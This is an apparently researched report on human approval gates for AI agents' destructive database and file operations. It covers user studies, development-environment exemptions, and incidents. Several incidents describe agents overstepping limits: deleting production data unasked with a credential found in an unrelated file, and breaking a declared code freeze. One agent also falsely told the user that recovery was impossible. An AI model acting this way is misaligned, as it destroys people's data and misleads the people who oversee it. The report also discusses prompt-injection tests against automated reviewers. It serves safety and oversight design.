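The model can't waive approval for an action in the "always" group, so its mistakes affect only the uncertain cases. As with MCP's annotations, one label for the whole `execute_sql` tool would be too coarse, so the shop should label each kind of statement, with DROP TABLE under "always" and a plain SELECT on a table under "never".

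Magentic-UI also involves the user in planning. It asks about unclear requests, then lists its planned steps in plain language, which the user can edit. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues expect this to take less effort than correcting a misunderstanding after hours of work. For deletions, the user must also approve the exact operation.

### The argument that human judgment is indispensable

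Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that no automated reviewer can fully replace people. Their most persuasive reason is that only the user knows some of the necessary facts. They also argue that it is more reliable for users to state what they want than for a model to infer it. For example, a model that has to decide whether a file is "relevant" can guess wrong, but a rule that allows an agent to read one folder needs no interpretation.

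They add that a model guarding another model may have the same weaknesses, so text that misleads the agent could also mislead its reviewer. Auto mode partly addresses this by hiding tool outputs from the automated reviewer. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through planted text succeeded in auto mode. But this is little evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts.

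Their argument from industry practice has weakened over time. None of the 21 production systems they surveyed automatically checked an agent's actions against the user's request, which they took as evidence that companies had learned to rely on people. The count was arguably out of date from the start, since Ji and colleagues published their test of auto mode on 4 April 2026. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, and sessions where it is unavailable start with manual approval. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable automatic reviewer, although by default it examines only requests that go beyond the workspace.

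The tester study measured whether people notice a command that anyone should refuse. Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with commands that are right for one user and wrong for another, so the study does not refute the rest of the argument. Auto mode's poor results on ambiguous requests fit their view. But Ji and colleagues did not give the same requests to people, so nobody has shown that a user with an approval prompt would have done better. A user who knows enough to judge a command may still approve it without stopping to think.

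Wang and colleagues accept that current approval prompts work badly and turn users into "OK-button machines". They propose asking users only about risky actions and settling unclear points during planning, when users are already thinking about the task.

### Rules written in advance

Having people set rules in advance might help if they approve too much in the moment. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"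 for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved deleting an old timesheet for good, when asked | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
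| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who approved each action. The 14.5-point difference from the group with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. Some participants approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. It is unclear why this group approved more often than the others when asked. Writing the rules may have made people trust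 the actions they were asked about, but Yan's study can't test this.

Asking for approval is reasonable when a rule covers a category as broad as all deletions, because banning them would block useful ones and allowing them would permit harmful ones. Narrower rules, such as separate ones for test rows and backups, leave fewer cases to decide later.

Yan's participants faced no real losses and supervised only one short day. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, although excluding these participants gave a similar result. The study is most useful as a warning that "ask" isn't a safe middle setting, because its protection depends on how the person responds to the prompt.

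The results from the group with the model also suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to fix approvals. The model picked out every unrequested action and cut the prompts from 18 to 10, yet people blocked no more of those actions than the group that saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so a filter could help more in a long coding session, but the person would still have to recognize a bad request.

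### Fewer requests with more information

A gate for destructive operations should therefore filter out routine cases first and tell the approver what the remaining commands would do. Fixed rules can allow harmless reads and block forbidden operations without involving anyone. An automated reviewer can examine uncertain commands, and a person can decide on operations that could cause lasting loss.

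Suppose an agent makes 60 tool calls while it archives the shop's old orders. Fifty are queries, and seven create or change tables in a scratch database the agent built that morning. The other three copy 12,418 orders to an archive table, compare the totals and delete the originals from production. If the manager has to approve every call, the delete might be the sixtieth prompt. With filtering, the manager gets one request that shows the three steps as a plan, with the exact statements, the row counts, some sample orders and the time needed to restore them. The manager can notice that the archive leaves out the payment records, which isn't visible in any single statement.

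The automated reviewer should not be able to approve the production delete in the manager's place. Claude Code applies a user's permission rules before it consults the automated reviewer, so a team can deny the agent direct access to production in those rules and send the delete through a separate approval step. The automated reviewer can still check the request first and reject obvious mistakes, so the manager doesn't have to read them.

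None of these studies measured whether people catch more dangerous deletions when they see a plan with its consequences. The design of showing them both is based on findings that people caught less after many prompts, that they rejected plans more often, and that Caper's model benefited from seeing actual effects. A team that adopts this design can plant a harmless test request among its approvals to see whether its approvers notice.

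## Why teams exempt development environments

An agent building a feature for an online shop may drop and rebuild the test database twenty times in a day. Requiring approval for every DROP TABLE would interrupt the developer each time to protect tables that a script can recreate in a minute. Some teams therefore have a written policy that exempts development environments. The exemption can also arise without a team decision, when one developer turns off approval in a local settings file and colleagues copy it.

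No published survey appears to count the organizations that exempt development databases from approval. The nearest figures cover agents in general and don't separate development from production. In a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, 62% vary their approval policy by department or function, and 52% decide whether to involve a person based on whether an action can be undone. OutSystems' *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* reports that 52% of organizations let agents run with reduced direct oversight. Most of the evidence about teams' motives concerns coding agents in general, so it applies to databases only indirectly.

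### How developers set their permissions

Anthropic published figures from June 2026 on how Claude Code users had changed their permission settings.

| What users had done | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users | Rules that users created by hand |
| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users | Anyone who had done either, even once |
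| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions | Sessions, so frequent users count more |

An allow-rule can be narrow, such as one that lets the agent run the project's tests, but many were broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or connect to a database and drop a table. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all users, in which case nearly every user with an allow-rule had one that broad, or only of users with a rule, in which case about 24% of all users did. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

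The figures don't show where the agents were running. A session in bypass mode might run in a throwaway container that holds no passwords, where approval prompts would protect almost nothing, or on a laptop with access to the shop's live orders. The figures also date from before auto mode became the default. Still, they show how a developer can accidentally remove the approval requirement for a database. A developer who allows all Python commands to avoid prompts about test scripts also allows any Python script that empties the development database.

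### Interruptions and overnight work

The most direct reason is that approval requests interrupt work. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. One interviewee said that approvals defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another reads each request before deciding and finds this exhausting.

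Running several agents at once multiplies the interruptions. In an Adaptavist survey of 1,000 developers, reported in ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, about 82% said they regularly use multiple agents for a task. If four agents each ask for approval every ten minutes, the developer gets a prompt every two and a half minutes on average, usually from a different agent than the previous one.

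Approval requests sent at night may go unanswered until morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Nuro's research agents run an experiment, measure the result, change something and try again. If one of these agents had to wait for approval at 10:20 p.m., the team would lose the rest of the night.

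Nuro ran its agent overnight without a full exemption by using auto mode, in which an automated reviewer can block an action. Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer had built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through a chat application. Nuro's engineers hated watching prompts, but the company thought that skipping all permissions was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. A team without a comparable tool may find that bypass mode, which skips permission checks, is the only quick way to keep an agent running overnight.

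Anthropic also reports that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't prove that fewer prompts caused the difference, because Anthropic doesn't describe how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between users. If developers who already open ten pull requests a week switch to auto mode because prompts bother them most, while those who open eight stay with manual approval, the first group would ship 25% more even if the setting had no effect. Some users may also have moved to a newer model at the same time. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how large they are or how many the team later had to fix.

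Even if auto mode caused the increase, the figure would measure the gain from replacing human approval with an automated reviewer. The further gain from removing that reviewer too could be small.

### The belief that development data is disposable

A development database often begins with a script that creates the tables and fills them with invented customers. Anyone can rebuild it at that stage, so the data is correctly called disposable. Over the following months people add to it, and nobody checks whether the data is still disposable. *AI strategy blind spot*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that protect production carefully but treat other environments as temporary and lower-risk, although these often end up holding real sensitive data.

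Surveys support that description. *What's In Your Development Database?* (Ozar, 2024), a database consultant's informal poll, found that about half of respondents let developers work with unmasked production data, down from about two thirds in 2019. In a 2024 survey by Redgate, which sells database tools, respondents could choose more than one answer; 43% used a full-size production backup in development and testing, 28% used part of the production data and 47% used synthetic data.

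Teams copy real data because invented data makes a poor test. Ozar's clients struggle to reproduce certain performance problems with synthetic data, because it is too evenly distributed and lacks the oddities that real users create. Masking, which replaces names and other personal details in a real copy, keeps the distribution but takes work, because someone has to mark every sensitive column and update the list whenever a table changes. Perforce's *Why Data Protection Breaks Down in Practice* (2026) reports a survey of more than 500 enterprise leaders, in which 24% said they leave some sensitive data unprotected outside production because protection degrades its quality, 23% because protection takes too much effort and 14% because it slows innovation.

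*High Confidence, Persistent Risk* (2026), a survey by the masking-software vendor Perforce, states that 84% of organizations allow exceptions to their data rules outside production. That figure includes reasonable precautions, such as keeping less data and using a limited data set. The 29% who allow exceptions when the business accepts the risk are a better measure of lax practice. The survey also found that nearly all the organizations hold regulated data outside production, and that 34% had experienced a breach or theft there. K2view, another masking vendor, reports in *Only 4% of development and test environments are fully compliant* (2026) that 76% of organizations had a sensitive-data incident outside production within three years.

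These surveys are about who can see the data, which is a different risk from deletion. If an agent deletes a copy of the shop's customer table from a development database, the original is still in production, so the copied rows may be the easiest part of the environment to replace. Even so, Perforce says most organizations wait more than a day, and often weeks, for a fresh dataset. Data that exists only in development, such as test cases that an employee wrote by hand, is the hardest to replace, and none of these surveys measured how much of it there is.

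### Trust in isolation

People are less cautious with an agent when they think its environment limits the damage it can do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when the access had a clear limit. Three interviewees paid less attention to an agent's requests because they relied on its sandbox.

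That is sensible when the environment is actually isolated. But isolation depends on an environment's network connections and credentials, not on whether it is used for development. A sandbox on a developer's laptop may confine the agent to one folder and still let it reach a development database that six colleagues share on another server. Teams can easily extend the trust that the sandbox deserves to everything with "dev" in its name, including that database.

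Of the same respondents, 69.2% were less likely to grant permission to delete files, and 23.4% would never grant permission to delete. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is sound, prefers to do it by hand. The survey covered environments and types of action in separate questions, so it can't show which matters more when an agent asks to delete a table in a development database, which is the kind of case an exemption covers.

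If people applied both preferences, they would let an agent do almost anything in an isolated environment but still review deletions. Bypass mode doesn't allow this because it turns off the prompts for both routine commands and deletions. Some exemptions may be wider than the people who set them would choose if the tool had a separate setting for deletions.

Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to answer. Just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The percentages are also based on self-reports, which can differ from what people do in practice.

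### Habit

About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approve requests by default. The researchers think the first figure is probably too low, since people may not notice that they are paying less attention. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

A developer who clicks "don't ask again" on an approval prompt at the end of a long day may intend only to finish the current task, but the saved setting can still be in force a month later, when the agent is working on something else. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect only fatigue or a deadline.

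An agent's autonomy also depends heavily on who is using it. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Developers who granted more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review. If a team has no common rule, the protection of a shared development database may depend on the settings of its least cautious member.

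### Deadlines and the reputation of approval

Deadlines weaken review even among people who believe in it. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the agent's work, checking that the result ran and shipping it. Another said they often approve requests without much thought because they are rushing to finish.

Managers can add to this pressure by measuring AI use. Atlassian's developer survey, reported in ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, found that four in ten developers use AI more than they need to because they feel their employer expects it. Six in ten said their employer treats AI use as a measure of productivity. A developer at such a company has a reason to remove anything that pauses an agent, because pauses lower their measured AI use.

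Some organizations appear to accept the risk openly. Redgate (2026) reports that 58% of 2,162 database practitioners and executives are willing to accept higher security risk in exchange for efficiency, based on whether they agreed that more exposure to data breaches is "a price we have to pay" for the speed that AI brings. This probably overstates how many have made a deliberate trade, because someone could agree out of resignation without being willing to accept the risk in their own database.

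Approval also had a poor reputation in software teams before agents arrived. Many companies required a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve changes to production. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a research program on software delivery, reports that in 2019 survey results, outside approval slowed delivery and there was no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. The research also found support for the explanation that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which are riskier. The book *Accelerate* (2018) had reported a similar result from surveys between 2014 and 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

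Correlations like these can't settle whether the boards worked. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software and opposes the boards, notes that some companies set up a board after a series of failed releases. If the board then lowered such a company's failure rate to the average, a survey would find no link between boards and failures, even though the board had helped.

British evidence is mixed. The FCA's *Implementing technology change*, a 2021 review by the UK's financial regulator, covered more than a million production changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes still led to an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The regulator questioned how much assurance the boards provided. However, the approval rate may be high partly because teams fixed or withdrew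 weak proposals before the meeting, and major changes are harder to begin with. Firms with longer-standing governance arrangements also had more successful changes, as did firms that released smaller changes more often.

None of this research tested an approval gate for a single deletion, and nearly all of it is about production. It gives developers good grounds to resist approval by a distant committee, but much weaker grounds to resist a prompt that shows a colleague one statement and its row count. DORA itself recommends that a colleague review each change, supported by automated tests. It also lists treating all changes equally as a mistake, because people then can't concentrate on the risky ones. This supports a lighter process in development.

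### What auditors ask for

Companies often build approval steps because auditors will ask to see them, and audit rules can concentrate on production. For example, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), which covers organizations that handle payment card data, requires documented approval by authorized people for changes to the production environment. It also requires the reason for each change, its security impact, tests and a procedure for recovering from failure. The approval rule doesn't apply to development or test environments.

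The standard also accepts that developers will have broader privileges there. It describes these environments as "often less secure" because they change constantly, and gives the example of a developer who uses an administrator account in development and an ordinary user account in production. An agent that inherits the developer's administrator account could drop every table in the development database without breaking the rule on change approval.

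These priorities make sense because the standard exists to protect card data. If an agent deletes a test database full of invented card numbers, no cardholder is harmed. According to a separate answer on the council's website, *Can PCI DSS compliance be determined by testing only pre-production environments*, an assessor can't complete an assessment until the production environment is in use. So a company preparing for an assessment has good reason to spend its limited time on production.

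PCI DSS attaches conditions to this lighter treatment. Access controls must separate development from production so that a problem in one can't spread to the other. Live card numbers may not appear in development unless that environment belongs to the protected card-data systems and meets every applicable requirement. In Perforce's survey, 60% of organizations had data subject to PCI DSS outside production. Some may protect it fully, but a team that copies real payment records into an ordinary development database can't cite the standard to justify relaxed controls there.

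An audit is also a poor measure of the risk of losing work. An auditor who checks how the shop approves production changes has no reason to ask whether the only copy of a half-finished redesign is in a development database.

### Who gains and who bears the loss

Suppose a developer turns off approval prompts, lets an agent work all afternoon and finishes a feature a day early, but the agent also resets the shared development database. A tester loses a week of hand-built cases, and an infrastructure engineer spends the evening trying to restore them. The developer saves time every day and may go months without an accident, but when one happens, most of the loss falls on colleagues who gained nothing from the exemption.

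If the database is private and on the developer's own laptop, the person who saves time by skipping approval is also the one who would lose the data, so they can be trusted to weigh the two reasonably well. The incentives get worse as more people share the environment, and worse still if the agent's credentials reach another team's systems.

A Spacelift survey of 406 IT and platform leaders in North America found this pattern for AI-written code. Help Net Security's *Most teams will ship AI-written infrastructure code with little review* (2026) reports that most organizations say AI has made their developers faster, and most also say it has put new demands on their infrastructure teams. In roughly two thirds of organizations, developers adopted AI first. The respondents lead the teams that take on the extra work, so they may overstate it, and Spacelift sells infrastructure management software.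 The survey also did not cover who bears the loss when an agent deletes a development database.

Security staff face the opposite incentive. They may take the blame for an accident but lose little when an approval delays someone else's work, so they can ask for too many gates. In a survey by Caylent, a cloud consultancy, respondents named security teams (54.5%) and compliance and risk teams (48%) as the main internal obstacles to AI agents, while only 16% named engineers, according to Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026). These figures don't show whether the objections were justified, but they suggest that developers and security staff often start from different positions. A development exemption is an easy compromise because security staff keep the gate on production and developers get rid of most of their prompts. The people who depend on the shared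 test data may have no part in the discussion.

It may also be nobody's job to decide what agents can delete in a development database, since developers use it but an infrastructure team hosts it. In Deloitte's *2026 State of AI in the Enterprise* survey, about 80% of organizations lacked mature governance for agents, which includes clear rules about which decisions need human approval. Redgate's *2026 State of the Database Landscape* found that 64% struggle to apply consistent practices across their environments and 63% find managing access rights difficult and time-consuming. After a deletion, it can be hard to establish what happened, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit what their agents do.

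### The case for the exemption

The best argument for exempting development is that people have limited attention and should save it for production. Participants in Anthropic's tester study approved most of the dangerous commands, especially after many prompts. If developers approve nearly everything, a prompt before each reset of a test database takes time and prevents few accidents. It may also leave them less alert when a request about live orders arrives. That effect is still a guess, because no study has tested whether removing prompts in development makes people more careful in production.

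Development environments also give people a place to make mistakes. An agent testing a migration has to apply it, see it fail, reset the database and try again, perhaps dozens of times. Each reset is a destructive operation, and a person approving every one would learn nothing new from the fifteenth. If a script can restore the database in a minute, running it after an accident takes less effort than preventing the accident, and it works even if no one was paying attention.

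Developers seem to want the level of supervision to depend on the consequences of the agent's actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. One engineer in Vorwerck's customer stories uses auto mode for most work but verifies each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Both examples support lighter supervision of other work, though an automated reviewer still checks the engineer's routine work.

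Software can also enforce the boundary of an exemption. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run chains of computing jobs. By default, an agent can edit files inside the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt. It always needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory or to submit a workflow to run. The designers added the rule about other directories after using the system, because a write to a startup file or to the agent's own settings could change what the agent is allowed to do.

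This exemption depends on a list of directories, so nobody has to judge whether the work counts as "development". The shop could do the same for its databases. An agent could reset a scratch database that only it uses, but would need approval to edit the file that holds the database address, because that address determines which database the next reset erases.

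## How exempted environments lead to lost data

A team that exempts its development environment from approval assumes that an agent working there can't damage anything outside it and nothing inside it is hard to replace. At least one of these assumptions was wrong in each of four incidents made public between July 2025 and September 2026. None of the accounts describes a written exemption, but in all four the user believed that the agent's work was separate from the data the agent destroyed.

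Public incidents show how agents can destroy data but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work in the same months without deleting anything important. Spectacular losses are also more likely to become public, since a developer who loses a test database will usually rebuild it and tell nobody. The PocketOS founder's post about the company's deleted database drew more than 6.8 million views within days, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026).

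### A credential that worked everywhere

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It was running in Cursor, a popular coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of what followed:

1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
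2. It needed an API token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token also allowed every other operation on Railway's API, including deleting production volumes. The agent sent a single request, and within nine seconds the production database and the backups stored on its volume were gone.

A staging task was wrongly assumed to affect only staging, but nothing enforced that limit. Railway checked the token, which was valid for production. Agents in Kaya and colleagues' study also sometimes used a stronger credential that they came across.

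When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Its explanation, like OpenClaw's reply about the deleted email, is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also cited a rule against destructive Git commands, which did not literally cover a request to a hosting company. PocketOS had further safety rules in its project settings, but no code enforced them.

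Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that some tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Such a token might not have helped. If the domains belonged to the live service, the natural choice would have been a token for the production environment, which might still have allowed the deletion of a production volume. PocketOS needed a token limited to domain changes, but the only option with detailed permissions that Abdelwahab lists is a login method designed for outside applications.

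An approval prompt in Cursor might have stopped the deletion, but it would have given the approver little information, because the request identified the volume by a code and did not mention production. An attentive developer could still have asked why fixing a credential problem required deleting storage. Railway was in a better position to request approval because it could look up which service used the volume and include that in the prompt. Its dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since removed this difference.

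Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. A message to Crane's phone would have been a much stronger test than typing the name, which an agent could supply as easily as models supplied `confirm=true`.

Keeping the token away from the agent would have prevented the loss without requiring human approval. According to Information Age, critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, and Crane answered that the agent had found the access itself. The distinction matters little in practice, since an agent can use any credential in a file it can read. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane accepts some responsibility, saying the company's own mistake was having a production key on its computer.

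Because of the deletion, rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and helped customers reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

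Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. According to Leib, Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Most of the disruption therefore came from the time it took to learn that a usable copy existed and to reach someone who could restore it. A company that has to ask its provider whether a backup exists may not get an answer before its customers need the data.

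### Infrastructure shared to save a few dollars

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, lost the production infrastructure of the platform for its online data courses while setting up a different website. Grigorev's newsletter, alexeyondata, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev used Terraform to manage the course platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and added the new site to the same setup. The agent, Claude Code, advised keeping the two separate, but Grigorev wanted to avoid paying perhaps $5 to $10 a month for a second private network. A mistake made while working on the new site could then also affect the course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

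The accident took about an hour on the evening of 26 February 2026:

1. Around 10 p.m., Grigorev began deploying the new site from a new computer. The state file, where Terraform records what it manages, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and canceled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
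3. Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could use it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then announced that it would finish the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, which removes the resources listed in the state file. It argued that this was cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found that logical and let it run.

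The command destroyed the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers that ran the platform. It would have targeted the duplicates if it had used the state file from the canceled run. Instead it used the old file, which was still accurate enough for Terraform to find the production systems.

Grigorev assumed, reasonably given the instruction, that the cleanup covered only the new duplicates. But the state file determines what `terraform destroy` deletes, regardless of what the user asked for. With separate setups, each site would have had its own state file, and a command run for the new site would not have affected the course platform.

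Grigorev was following the agent's work and could have prevented the accident, but saw only a plausible explanation of the next step. An hour earlier, Grigorev had noticed a mistake from a list of resources and canceled the run. A saved plan for the destroy command would have listed the production database and offered the same chance to catch the error. A single incident is slim evidence, but it favors asking people to approve a list of what will be deleted rather than the agent's reason for deleting it.

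Terraform can prompt for its own confirmation before it destroys anything, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. Deletion protection on the database, which Grigorev turned on afterwards, would have been another barrier. An agent with a powerful enough credential could still turn it off, but that would be a separate step that would not look like routine cleanup.

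The automated snapshots disappeared along with the database. AWS's event log recorded a backup from 2 a.m. that day, but Grigorev could not open it. Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to the AWS bill. Support staff found a snapshot that customers could not see, and AWS restored that snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

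The recovery doesn't show that the original backup setup was adequate. Grigorev had never fully tested a restore, and for a day he had to consider that the data might be permanently lost. Saving $5 to $10 a month would not have been worth it even without the extra support charge.

### One database for development and production

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results.

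Lemkin thought development had its own database, but it shared one with production. SaaStr calls this the biggest problem and admits, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." An exemption for development would therefore have covered the live records. No approver could have relied on the environment's name, because the agent was working in development and production at the same time.

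The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent broke it despite eleven warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's count. If the agent had been limited to a read-only credential during the freeze, the database would have rejected the deletion.

An approval gate could also have prevented the data loss, but only if it covered every destructive statement in every environment. Lemkin would then have had to approve each reset during days of ordinary building, and that burden leads people to exempt development environments. Separate databases remove the conflict, because an agent can reset the development database freely while destructive operations on the production database still require approval.

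SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the service creates a production database when a user publishes an application, as long as the development database contains data. Users with an older type of development database have to turn this on themselves, so it's worth checking whether the databases are separate.

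Even when development and production have separate databases, changes to the development database can reach production. When a Replit user publishes an application, the service applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. If an agent drops a column that holds only test data in development, the next publication could drop the same column in production, where it holds customer data. In other systems, migration files carry such changes to production. An approval check on production has to examine each change when it arrives, because an exemption from approval in development can't count as approval for production.

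Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, although the agent had said this was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin says the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Someone who trusted the agent might have given up on recoverable data or overwritten it while starting again. After a deletion, a person should check the backups directly, since the agent may be wrong about them too.

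There are doubts about how serious the loss would have been. The Stack describes the application as a quickly built pet project, arguably too modest to be called "production", and notes that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts. These doubts are more about how much damage the incident did than why it happened. A larger business with a shared database would have been exposed to the same mistake.

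### Losses that never leave development

An agent can destroy valuable work without reaching production. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files. The post has since been removed, so the details below are the developer's account as relayed by TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Nobody appears to have confirmed them.

The files belonged to software for analyzing historical stock-options data. The developer asked Claude Code to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last had to replace an old test environment, called a mirror, with a fresh copy.

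The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case the developer's working files. When the agent cleared out the old mirror, the cleanup followed the junctions and deleted files there too. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that this took 103 seconds.

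The project was in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files so that bad edits can be undone, but the same cleanup also deleted Git's stored versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Commenters pointed out that a copy on a remote service such as GitHub would have survived.

The developer assumed that a test copy was separate from its original. A person reviewing the deletion might have made the same assumption, because removing an old test folder was part of the job and the folder's name would have looked right. An approval prompt showing only that name would probably not have helped, but one that included a file count might have. An approver who expected to remove about 7,300 files would probably have noticed a request to delete 55,550. The counting program would have had to follow the junctions, as the cleanup did, or it would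 have reported the smaller number.

Making the original files read-only for the agent would have been more reliable, because the operating system would then have blocked their deletion whichever path the cleanup took.

No production system was involved, so a policy that requires approval only in production would have had no effect. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports another loss of this kind, on a developer's own machine. Deleting such files may not harm customers, but it can destroy months of the developer's work.

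### Permission that outlives the task

In the four incidents, an agent reached valuable data through a credential, a shared system or a link between folders. A permission can also spread through an agent's memory, the notes some agents keep about a user between sessions. If a developer tells an agent to stop asking about small deletions in development, it may then ask less often everywhere.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested this with simulated tasks. They began with 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused development token. When the agent first asked for confirmation, a scripted user answered with one of six phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me", giving 120 combinations for each model. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

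The researchers then started a new session, loaded the note and gave the agent a task with much higher stakes. A model rated the stakes from 1 to 10, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. In 200 scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday matters such as housing or finance, an agent that looked at the details would find a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, nobody was available to ask, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal a problem. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking or checking.

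Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of runs without a note. With a note, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of scenario. The instructions in every run told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

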